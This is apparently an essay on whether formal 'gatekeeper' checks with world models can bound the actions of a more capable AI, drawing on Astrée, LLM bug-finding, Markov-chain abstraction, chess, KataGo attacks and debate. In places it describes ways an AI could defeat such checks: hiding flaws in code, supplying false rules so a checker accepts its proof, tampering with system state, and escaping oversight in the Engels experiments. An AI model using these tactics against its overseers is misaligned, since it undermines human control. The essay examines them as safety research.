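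However, Astrée's model leaves out the outside world far more than it simplifies the program. Blanchet and colleagues found that their analysis could not ignore any part of the code without raising false alarms. They also had to build in knowledge about this family of programs. For example, flight software passes sensor readings through digital filters, and early versions of Astrée raised many false alarms until the developers added a special method for bounding the filters' output.

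The guarantee is also narrow. Souyris and Delmas point out that a program free of run-time errors is not necessarily safe. It could still send an aircraft into a dive without making an arithmetic error. To prove that it won't, a verifier would need a model of the aircraft as well as of the code.

Astrée's developers also had unusually favourable programs to work with. They refined it on one that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm as false and improve the analysis until the alarm disappeared. The programs also avoid functions that call themselves and memory requested while running, two common features of C that are hard to analyse. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise, in which case the analyser's developers must adapt it. An AI that wrote new kinds of software every day would keep causing this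 problem, unless people restricted it to a style of code the analyser can handle.

The results are weaker when the software is harder to analyse. In *AstréeA*, Miné describes an extension for aircraft programs in which about a dozen threads run at once and share memory. The programs have more than 1.5 million lines, and a sound analysis must allow for every order in which the threads might interrupt one another. The first prototype raised tens of thousands of alarms. Further work reduced this to about a thousand, which is great progress for an engineer, but a gatekeeper would still block the program.

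Hatfield-Dodds could fairly reply that flight software is the sort of closed, well-understood setting he complains about, and Astrée's success gives little reason to expect non-vacuous bounds on something like human behaviour. But it does show that the rate of false alarms depends on more than how capable the checker is, because the engineers removed over 300 alarms by adding one piece of information about a table.

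### Recognising flaws that a stronger model found

Astrée covers only a few kinds of error in carefully restricted code, so it is little evidence for or against the critic's claim that recognising zero-days takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Recent tests of language models are more direct evidence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found old flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in another operating system, FreeBSD. Other people then tried much weaker models on the same flaws.

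Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that all eight small or cheap models he tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. Fort founded AISLE, which finds software flaws with AI and has an interest in showing that nobody needs Anthropic's model to do it. He had isolated the relevant function and told the models where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed hints about where to look and what kind of flaw to find.

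This help matters less to a gatekeeper than to someone searching an operating system, because the gatekeeper starts with the AI's output. If that output is a short change to one function, it is already isolated. But an AI trying to hide a flaw wouldn't point to the dangerous line, and a change may be harmful only in combination with code in a distant file.

A reader found a more serious problem by giving one of the models the repaired version of the function, which the model also reported as flawed. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18. A program that always answered "flawed" would have done just as well on the flawed code, and most of these models were behaving rather like the model that sets u(a) = 1 everywhere.

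In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a follow-up in which the models received the whole file, 1,653 lines long, and reviewed their own findings over several rounds. Three models took part in both tests, so their results can be compared:

| Test | Flagged the flawed version | Cleared the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, single answer | 9 of 9 runs | 5 of 9 runs |
| Whole file, several rounds of review | 6 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

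The extra review removed false alarms, but the models also missed the real flaw more often. The files and prompts also differed, so the review may not explain the whole change. One of the three models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all 12 runs, although it uses only about 5 billion parameters at a time. At least for this flaw, a model can tell bad code from good even if it is far less capable than the model that found the flaw.

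Evidence from subtler flaws supports the critic's view. The OpenBSD flaw depends on certain comparisons going wrong when numbers become very large. Fort tried eight models on it. Only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole problem, and another answered that the code was robust. Fort also reports that no model in the follow-up found certain flaws that his company had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

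Without isolation, false alarms become the main difficulty. Fort ran a cheap model over the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs, including one that seems to have been there for 26 years. This works well for people hunting bugs, who can ignore a long list of doubtful findings, but a gatekeeper would have to block all the code on the list.

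In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files. One freely available model produced 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw Anthropic had reported. The model missed that flaw because its analysis relied on a safety check that the code did not contain. In repeat runs on the same file, the model found the flaw 17 times out of 17.

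He then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the code in each finding. This cut the 30 findings to 5, and when he gave the model the real flaw separately, it kept that flaw in all five runs. As with Astrée, a better question about the code made the results more useful without a change to the model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) likewise credits the surrounding workflow, and reports using it to reproduce Anthropic's findings with ordinary commercial models.

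None of these checks is sound, though. At a rate of one miss in 18 runs, about one of the 20 harmful changes in the invented example would get through if all were as hard to recognise as the FreeBSD flaw. Running the model several times and blocking a change whenever any run flags it would catch more of them, but it would also raise more false alarms and wouldn't help with a flaw that the model misses every time. A record of success on known flaws doesn't provide the upper bound u(a) for a new piece of code, because the next flaw may be of a kind that none of the tests included.

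## When most of the world can be left out of the model

Skalse hoped that people could leave most of the world's complexity out of a model and still predict the safety-relevant variables. The critic's third premise is that they can't, because those variables may depend on anything. Both positions can be stated exactly for Markov chains, a standard kind of probabilistic model, and each is true of only some systems.

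A Markov chain has a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to every state at the next step. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Leaving a detail out of the model means merging the states that differ only in that detail. If the hospital has two boilers and the model leaves out which one is running, two states become one.

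### The condition for merging states

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out in 1960 when merging loses nothing. In the version that *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives, one divides the states into blocks Y₁, …, Yᵣ and requires, for every pair of blocks Yᵢ and Yⱼ, that

p(Yⱼ | x) is the same for every state x in Yᵢ.

States can share a block if, for any given block, they all have the same probability of moving into it. These shared probabilities define a smaller chain that predicts movements between blocks exactly, whatever state the system starts in. Kemeny and Snell called a chain that meets this condition lumpable. For a safety model, harmful and harmless states must also be in different blocks.

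A model of the weather in the Land of Oz, which is always sun, rain or snow, can merge rain and snow into "bad weather", because swapping them leaves every transition probability unchanged. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* uses symmetries of this kind as a general test for a valid merge. Such symmetries help anyone building a partial model, because people can often recognise them without knowing the probabilities. For example, an engineer may know that two boilers are identical without knowing how often either breaks down.

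Finding a good merge is harder than checking one. There are about 52 trillion ways to divide just 20 states into blocks, and *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) concludes that its condition alone is no use for finding the right division, even in chains of moderate size. The search is much easier if it starts from the specification. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) describes a procedure that begins with all the states in one block. Applied to safety, the procedure would first separate the harmful states from the rest, then split any block whose members differ in their chances of entering some other block, and stop when no block needs splitting.

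The procedure's computation grows with the cube of the number of states, so a million states could take about 10¹⁸ operations for each action the AI can take. The procedure also needs the full list of states and probabilities, which nobody has for a hospital, let alone the world.

### A chain with three states

Suppose the hospital has a valve that mixes cold water into the hot. In state 1 the valve works, in state 2 it is stuck, and in state 3 a patient has been scalded. Each step is a day, and the chain never leaves state 3.

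If every tap has its own thermostat, a stuck valve may make no difference to the risk of a scald. If that risk is 0.01 a day in both safe states, the states meet Kemeny and Snell's condition, so the model can merge them and leave out the valve. It still gives exactly the right risk of a scald within ten days, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

Without the thermostats, the daily risk is still 0.01 when the valve works but 0.5 when it is stuck, so the two states no longer meet the condition. A sound model can still merge them if it allows any daily risk between 0.01 and 0.5, but the verifier must then assume a risk of 0.5 every day. That gives a risk of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, within ten days.

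That may be far too pessimistic. Suppose the valve sticks at random, so that each day without an earlier scald has a 1% chance of being a stuck-valve day, whatever happened the day before. The average daily risk is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149, and the true risk over ten days is about 14%. A model that merges the two states and uses this average gets the right answer, but only if the system starts in state 2 with 1% probability. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls a chain weakly lumpable when merging works for some starting distribution but perhaps not for others.

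An AI that can jam the valve can also undo the average:

| What decides whether the valve is stuck | Daily risk | Risk within ten days |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter, because the taps have thermostats | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance, with the valve stuck on 1% of days | 1.49% on average | 14% |
| The AI jams it on the first day, then chance takes over | 50%, then 1.49% on average | 56% |
| The AI keeps it jammed | 50% | 99.9% |

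The 99.9% bound was far too pessimistic for random faults, but it is exactly right for an AI that keeps the valve jammed. The averaged model would still give 14% in that case.

A general result shows where the averaged model goes wrong. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove that the error of a reduced chain after k steps is at most

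(error in the starting distribution) + k × (largest error added per step).

The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. If the AI jams the valve with a single command on the first day, the averaged model starts from probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 when the true ones are 0 and 1. That error of 1.98 makes its forecast nearly worthless, even though the model has the dynamics right and adds no error at any later step.

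### When every hidden detail matters

At the other extreme, some systems have no detail that can be dropped. One example is a system with n hidden switches, each on or off, in which harm occurs whenever an odd number of them are on. A model that records all but one of the switches can't determine whether that number is odd or even, because it depends on the missing switch. If that switch is equally likely to be on or off, the model gives a 50% chance of harm in every case, so it does no better than a model that records nothing. If the AI has access to the missing switch's position, it can tell safe commands from harmful ones when the model can't.

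The critic's premise is strongest here because the one safety-relevant variable depends on everything. Yet a small model may still be enough. Suppose the AI's commands can only flip switches. Each flip changes whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so the model can merge all the even states into one block and all the odd states into another. With 20 switches, this reduces 1,048,576 states to two. Someone has to count the switches that are on once, or build a sensor that reports whether that number is odd, but after that the model only needs to track flips.

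If the AI can also give commands such as "turn switch 7 off", the small model no longer works. The command changes the total if switch 7 was on and does nothing if it was already off. Two even states that differ in switch 7 lead to different results, so they can't share a block. With one such command for every switch, the model needs all 1,048,576 states. A gatekeeper with only the information that the total was even would have to reject all of these commands, including the ones that do nothing.

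The critic's premise is therefore false as a general rule. The thermostats make the valve irrelevant, and the model needs only two states for the switches if commands can only flip them. The premise does hold for the switches once the AI can set them individually. Both sides have to argue from the dynamics of the particular system, because showing that a variable depends on many others settles little.

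Real systems differ widely in this respect. Every molecule in a tank affects its temperature, but mainly through the molecules' average energy, so engineers can ignore the individual motions. Software is often more like the switches, since changing one character in a program can open a security hole. That may be why the critic's most convincing example was a zero-day.

### What makes a simplified model sound

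Lumpability asks for more than safety requires, because it demands that the smaller model be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues define a looser relation, the *sound abstraction*, for their scheme. Let X be the set of detailed states of a system, and let f : X → ΔX be its dynamics, which assign to each state a probability distribution over the next one. The simplified model has a set of coarse states A and its own dynamics g : A → ΔA. A relation a : X → 𝒫A connects the two by listing, for each detailed state, the coarse states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

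f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the system takes a step and somebody then describes the result in coarse terms. On the right, somebody describes the present state in coarse terms and the simplified model then takes a step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side must allow for everything that can happen on the left.

Suppose the hospital's tank is at 42.3 degrees. The coarse description might be "between 41 and 43", and the model predicts "between 41.2 and 43.5" after one minute on the high setting. The real tank warms by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees, so it ends between 42.5 and 42.8, within the predicted range. If the same holds for every temperature in the first range, this step is sound. Ten sound steps in a row give the upper limit of 48 degrees that the gatekeeper calculated at the start.

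A model with a single state that means "anything may happen" is a sound abstraction of every system, but a gatekeeper that used it would pass nothing. The smallest adequate model is therefore the smallest sound one whose bounds are tight enough to pass the good outputs people want. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract set of states can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

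Showing that a simplified model is sound under this definition requires comparing it with f, the real dynamics. If that comparison takes a complete model of f, people would need the large model before they could justify the small one, so simplifying would gain them little.

Software verifiers have avoided this problem. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long build an abstract model directly from a program, without constructing the full model, and use it to prove properties of the program. *Out of Control* (2020) does something similar for probabilistic programs, choosing which variables to work out in detail based on the property being checked. But both methods start from the text of a program, which already determines what the program can do, and nobody has such a text for a hospital.

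For physical systems, people can use facts about f that are much weaker than f itself. If nothing else heats the water, a 35-kilowatt burner can't warm 1,000 litres by more than about half a degree a minute, because it doesn't supply enough energy. This limit holds whatever the patients do, and an engineer can establish it without forecasting anything else about the building. The simplified model is only as trustworthy as such facts. Where nobody knows a comparable limit, as with the effects of advice on a patient, the awkward question remains open.

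### Merging states that are almost alike

Exact merging is also sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If the daily risk is 0.0100 with a working valve and 0.0101 with a stuck one, Kemeny and Snell's condition fails, although the difference hardly matters. Measured probabilities nearly always differ in some decimal place. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) warns that slight changes in the numbers can produce vastly different blocks of merged states.

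Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, therefore allow a tolerance, ε. Roughly, two states count as alike if, wherever one can go next, the other can go somewhere that is also alike, with a probability at most ε lower. They prove that the probability of any event within k steps then differs between the two states by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which is never more than kε. For the two valve states, ε is 0.0001, so ignoring the valve changes a ten-day risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bound can't be improved in general, because for some pairs of states the difference is exactly this large.

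Bian and Abate try their method on an invented resort where rain depends on the humidity, which can take infinitely many values. They divide the humidity into 1,000 bands, which leaves 2,000 states, and calculate the chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The reduced model gives 36.54%. Their theorem guarantees that this is less than one percentage point from the true figure. They could also calculate the true figure directly, and it is 36.58%.

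An error of that size would be fine for a travel agent, but Dalrymple's sample specification requires a risk below one in ten thousand. Keeping the merging error that small over 1,000 steps requires a tolerance of about one in ten million per step, and few probabilities outside physics and engineering are known so precisely. Builders can avoid needing this precision by giving each block the risk of its most dangerous member, though, as usual, this means rejecting some good outputs.

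How much a small difference between two states matters also depends on the time limit. Suppose one state never leads to harm and another does so with a probability of one in a million per step. Over ten steps, their risks differ by only about one in a hundred thousand. With no time limit, the first still never leads to harm, but the second almost certainly does. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) points out that the error bound for a limited number of steps carries over to properties without a time limit only under further assumptions.

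Tolerances can also add up within a single block. The valve might have 101 positions, from shut to fully open, each with a scalding risk one percentage point higher than the last. Neighbouring positions are almost alike, but merging every pair of neighbours puts all the positions in one block, so the model can't distinguish the position that never scalds anyone from the one that always does. Bian and Abate prove that one definition in earlier papers permits this kind of mistake. However small the tolerance, the definition can count two states as alike when one is certain to reach a given outcome within two steps and the other never reaches it.

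All these bounds concern systems that run by themselves, but Ferns and colleagues allow for an agent that chooses actions. They measure the distance between two states under the action that makes the states differ most in immediate reward and in where they lead. Merging states at distance zero introduces no error. If the "reward" counts harm, the highest achievable total is the most harm that any choice of actions could cause, and their theorem limits how far merging can distort that total. The limit therefore holds even for an AI that picks the worst possible actions.

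The error bound again becomes large when the distant future counts. Ferns and colleagues discount each later step by a factor γ and merge states within a distance ε of a chosen state. With the weights they use in their experiments, the error is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², on a scale from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.001, this bound is 2% of the scale when γ is 0.9 and 20% when γ is 0.99. Discounting is also an odd way to treat safety, since an injury next year is no less serious than one today. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) has since extended such bounds to undiscounted totals, provided they are finite.

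### Removing variables that cannot affect the result

Program verifiers often leave out whole variables instead of merging states one by one. Loiacono, Palena and colleagues, in *Fast Cone-Of-Influence Computation and Estimation in Problems with Multiple Properties*, call one such method fundamental to checking hardware. The verifier starts with the variables that the specification mentions, adds every variable that directly affects those, and repeats this step with the new variables until it finds no more. The resulting set is the cone of influence. Variables outside the cone can't affect the result, so the verifier can delete them.

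*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) introduced a similar method for the statements of a program. A slice is a smaller program that reproduces a chosen part of the original's behaviour. *Towards Evaluating Size Reduction Techniques for Software Model Checking* (2017) explains that the verifier can make a separate slice for each safety requirement, and that the whole program is safe if every slice is safe. Several small models can thus replace one large model. Weiser also found that no general method can always find the smallest slice, so tools usually keep more statements than necessary.

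These methods would not shrink the hospital's model much. The patients' water use affects the tank's temperature, so the cone of influence includes the ward notices, the football and everything else the critic had in mind. If a model could leave out only variables with no influence at all, the critic would be largely right.

But a verifier can also leave out some of the variables that could affect the specification. Clarke's *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* describes an early method by the computer scientist Robert Kurshan that keeps only the parts of a system closest to the specification and treats all other variables as nondeterministic. If the verifier finds a course of events that breaks the specification, the method checks whether it could really happen. If it couldn't, the method adds variables to the model to rule it out, and the verifier tries again.

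The gatekeeper blocked the fifteen-minute boiler run because a tank that started at 43 degrees could reach 50.5. If a sensor shows that the tank is at 42 degrees, the gatekeeper can add that reading to its model. The highest temperature the tank could reach is then 42 + 15 × 0.5 = 49.5 degrees, so the command passes. The extra reading makes the check more useful, even though the model still contains nothing about patients or football.

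A model built this way grows only as far as the useful outputs require, but it isn't guaranteed to stay small. With the 20 switches and the commands that turn them off one at a time, a gatekeeper would eventually have to add all 20 switches to its model to pass every harmless command.

### How a more capable AI can require a larger model

The specification, the system's dynamics and the set of reachable outputs determine the size of the smallest adequate model. The AI's intelligence affects that size only through the outputs it can reach. Ferns and colleagues make this precise by defining equivalence so that two states may share a block only if, *for every action*, they give the same immediate reward and lead to each block with the same probability.

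States that match for every action also match for every sequence of actions and every strategy for choosing them, so an AI cannot exploit the difference between two merged states, however well it plans. If the AI can only switch the boiler on and off, a model that is exact for a poor planner is also exact for an excellent one. This is an exception to capability parity, because the AI can become arbitrarily better at planning without needing a better model.

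Adding an action, however, can split blocks but can never allow new merges, because the conditions for a larger set of actions include all the conditions for the smaller set. Suppose the hospital has mixing valves of two makes that respond identically to ordinary commands, so the model doesn't record which is which. Then a more capable AI discovers that a certain pattern of signals makes the older valves open fully. The specification still mentions only water temperature, and the valves haven't changed. But the model now has to record the make of each valve, or the gatekeeper has to block every output that might contain the pattern.

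The critic is therefore right that a more capable AI can make an old model inadequate, even if the required guarantee stays the same. The danger is greatest when the AI can write free text or code. A weak system has a negligible chance of producing a harmful string by accident, but a strong system can find the same string and use it deliberately.

Defenders can answer by fixing the set of outputs in advance. If the gatekeeper refuses everything that isn't on a short list of commands, a more capable AI can only choose more skilfully from the list, and a model that is exact for every listed command already accounts for that. But the list has to cover every way the AI can affect the system, including the timing of its commands if timing matters. And if the hospital bans all unusual signals to the valves, it also gives up any repairs the AI could have made with them.

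## Chess as a case where the model is simpler than the AI

A gatekeeper with a fixed list of permitted commands is somewhat like a chess referee, who allows only legal moves. Skalse used chess in his exchange with the critic to argue that a simple model can support a guarantee about a very strong AI. A child can learn how the pieces move in an afternoon, but no human now plays as well as the best programs.

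### A proof that nobody can win quickly

Skalse imagined developers who are training a chess program and want to be sure that no opponent can beat it in n moves or fewer. They could hire people to play against it, collect the games it loses and train it on those. He thought this would give only a weak guarantee, because there might be strategies the testers never think of. If the testers play 1,000 games without a win, the developers can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the program's chance of losing is below about 0.3%. But that figure only covers opponents who play like the testers, and someone with a strategy that none of them thought of might win every time.

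The developers could instead use a model of the rules. The verifier starts from the opening position, tries every legal move for the opponent, looks up the program's reply to each, and continues for n moves. If the program is never checkmated, no opponent can checkmate it within n moves. The model doesn't have to describe how the opponent thinks, because it treats the opponent as nondeterministic, meaning that it allows any legal move.

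The fastest checkmate comes on Black's second move, and only if White exposes the king. The two players can make their first two moves each in 197,281 ways, only eight of which end in checkmate. Suppose the program plays White and always makes the same move in the same position. Black has 20 possible first moves, the program has one reply to each, and Black then has up to about 30 second moves. The verifier can therefore check whether Black can force this checkmate by looking at a few hundred positions, without evaluating how good any move is.

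Skalse gave two reasons for expecting the rules to be easier to model than the player. The first is that a strange arrangement of pieces may confuse a program that has never practised anything like it, but the rules for moving the pieces stay the same. A rule model that developers train instead of writing by hand could contain errors, which the program might exploit, but Skalse expected it to be highly accurate.

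His second reason is that the range of possible players grows in complexity much faster than the game does. In a game with ten positions and three legal moves in each, a table of the rules has 30 entries, but there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible players, each with one chosen move for every position. This count doesn't quite prove his point, because a table describing any single player has only ten entries. Good play is hard mainly because the best move in one position depends on everything that could follow, whereas a learner can pick up the rules one move at a time.

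### What testers missed in Go

The board game Go has a real example in which testers missed a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. They found two weaknesses that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

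The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it was set to use. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this method, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

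KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet the attacker was so poor at Go that it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, and the program soon learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others: training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and building a Go program on a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers, which won 56% of games against the first defence, 42% against the second and 78% against the third, all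 with variants of the ring, when the defending programs examined 65,536 positions per move. The defences still made attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when it examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

Skalse's distrust of testing therefore seems justified. But KataGo had a perfect model of the rules of Go and used it to look ahead on every move. Its search mostly follows moves that its neural network rates highly, so it can examine millions of positions and still miss the line that beats it. A proof would have to cover every legal reply, and Go games last for hundreds of moves. A proof that covered only the next few moves might come too late, because the ring may be impossible to save once the opponent is a few moves from capturing it. So nobody could have used the model of the rules to prove KataGo safe from this attack.

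### Stating the rules, working out their consequences and checking a proof

A guarantee like the one Skalse describes requires three separate tasks: stating the model, working out what follows from it, and checking the finished proof. Stating the model is easy for chess, since a programmer can write down the rules in a few hundred lines of code.

Working out the consequences takes a lot of computation. White has 20 legal first moves. After Black's reply there are 400 possible sequences, after White's second move 8,902, and after Black's second move 197,281. Each of the last two turns multiplies the number by about 22. At that rate, there would be about 7 × 10²⁶ sequences after ten moves by each side.

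A proof about one program needs far fewer, because the verifier follows only one move whenever it is the program's turn. This reduces the number to roughly its square root, here 22¹⁰, or about 27 trillion. A large computer could manage that, but extending the guarantee from ten moves to twenty would multiply the work by another 27 trillion.

Nobody has proved how a game of chess ends if both sides play perfectly, and checkers, also called draughts, shows how much effort such a proof can take. The rules of checkers fit on a page, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989, and the proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations. The researchers didn't have to examine every position, because finding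 one good reply to each of the opponent's moves is enough to show that a player can avoid losing.

These computing demands bear on the critic's second objection, that a world model that takes too much computing to run is also hard to prove anything about. Chess partly supports him. Simulating each move takes almost no computing, but there are too many possible sequences of moves for a proof about a whole game to be feasible. A simulation of a hospital might have as many possible sequences, and each step would take far more computing.

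However, a proof doesn't always have to go through every case. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models write programs to play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. There are 547,337 possible games, but the first player can win all of them by starting with 1 and then answering every addition of k with 5 − k. The total after each of the first player's turns is then 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Anyone can check this argument in a few seconds, and a similar one would work if the target were 21 million.

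Chess has shortcuts of this sort too. A bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because every bishop move keeps it on the same colour. This holds for games of any length, and proving it doesn't require listing any games. Similarly, the energy limit on the hospital's boiler bounds the temperature without a simulation of the patients.

The critic's objection is therefore strongest for specifications without such a shortcut. Nobody knows one for "the program never loses", for example, though there is one for "the bishop stays on light squares".

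### Which parts of the proof the AI can supply

As Dalrymple proposed, the AI can do much of the hard work by finding the proof, and a small, trusted program can then check it.

Programmers have used this arrangement since 1996, when George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*. Suppose an operating system is about to run a program from a stranger. The system's owner sets a safety policy, for example that the program may read only a certain part of the memory. The stranger sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's software works out from the program and the policy what statement needs proving, then checks whether the proof establishes it. The owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or know how they found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way so that it breaks the policy, the proof will no longer fit.

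The owner's software, not the stranger, determines what has to be proved, including the rules for what each instruction does. In the gatekeeper, those rules are the world model, and an untrusted AI can't be allowed to supply them on its own authority. Suppose an AI submits both a strategy for the counting game and the rules, but gives the largest permitted addition as 3 instead of 4. Its strategy is to start with 1 and answer every addition of k with 4 − k, which takes the total through 5, 9, 13 and 17 to 21. Every step of the proof is correct under those rules, so the checker accepts it. In the real game, the opponent can add 4, which leaves the strategy with no legal reply.

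The AI may still suggest premises, but people need grounds for believing them that don't depend on the AI's honesty. In chess, people have the rule book, so a weak checker can be enough. The AI is better at finding moves and proofs, but it knows nothing about the rules that the checker doesn't.

Checking a proof also takes time. A simple program can check one line almost instantly, but a proof that lists 27 trillion sequences has at least 27 trillion lines. The AI helps most when it can find a short proof, as in the counting game.

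### Weaker judges of stronger systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also proposes a way to judge a very long argument without reading all of it. In this method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. For example, someone who knows only the rules of Go and how to count the score can't tell whether a strong program has chosen a good move. But they can have another copy of the program play its best reply, let the two copies finish the game, and see which has the higher score.

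Irving and colleagues also describe how a debate can settle an enormous calculation. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

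In general, a judge working alone in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, can answer only fairly easy questions. With help from two perfect debaters, the same judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than the class of problems the judge can solve alone, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

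The original method for debating a simulation worked only if the simulation involved no chance, and it assumed that the honest debater could do an unrealistic amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions that allow for chance and let the honest debater win with a modest amount of simulation, even against a liar who uses vastly more.

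Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit of about a million logic gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge can then settle the dispute by reading 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its output and two for its inputs.

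These theorems assume very strong debaters. In practice, a dishonest debater may present an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) lists as one of the method's limitations.

For world models, the more important assumption is that the judge can check the last step. In the circuit example, everyone already knows what each gate is supposed to do. In a dispute about the hospital, the last step might be whether a notice on the ward will send twelve more patients to the showers. A judge with no model of the patients can't settle that, however skilfully the debaters have narrowed the question. Irving and colleagues similarly note that there is no useful way to debate which side a coin landed on if nobody reveals it. Debate can greatly reduce the effort of working out a model's consequences, but the judge still needs the model.

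Engels and colleagues ran experiments on weaker overseers. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop or expose the other, the Houdini. They used the results to rate each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player 400 points behind on this scale wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then measured how these ratings rose with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers.

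The researchers used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

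| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. One finding from Backdoor Code is more encouraging for a weak checker. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of less capable models. Engels and colleagues note, however, that these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and that the Houdinis were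 only following instructions to deceive.

These figures suggest that a weaker model's opinion is a poor safeguard. They don't establish the critic's broader claim that a checker must be as capable as the AI, because the Guards had no explicit world model and no proof to check. They read text or code and judged it, and unlike a gatekeeper, they weren't designed to refuse whatever they couldn't show to be safe. A rule-checker for chess would probably play Mafia badly, but it would still reject any illegal move by the best chess player in the world.

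Engels and colleagues also expect that greater ability stops helping once a task is simple enough. In the counting game, models above a certain level found the perfect strategy, so further improvement didn't help them. Defenders of the gatekeeper would like to confine a powerful AI to tasks of this kind, where people know all the rules and a more intelligent AI can't get around them. The experiments don't show how many valuable tasks are like that.

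### Unknown rules and moves outside the board

Chess makes the defenders' case look easier than it usually is, because people invented the game and wrote down all its rules. The builders of the hospital's world model, by contrast, have to find out by experiment how the burner behaves, and they may never learn that its control sometimes jams. A proof that covers every listed possibility doesn't protect against an unlisted one, and engineers have overlooked possibilities even in machines they designed themselves.

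The model of chess also leaves out everything except the board. A program that no opponent can checkmate within twenty moves might still send harmful messages to its opponent. If it could write to the file that stores the position, it could move pieces in ways the rules forbid. The proof about checkmate would still be correct, but it assumes the rules of chess, which the program would no longer be following.

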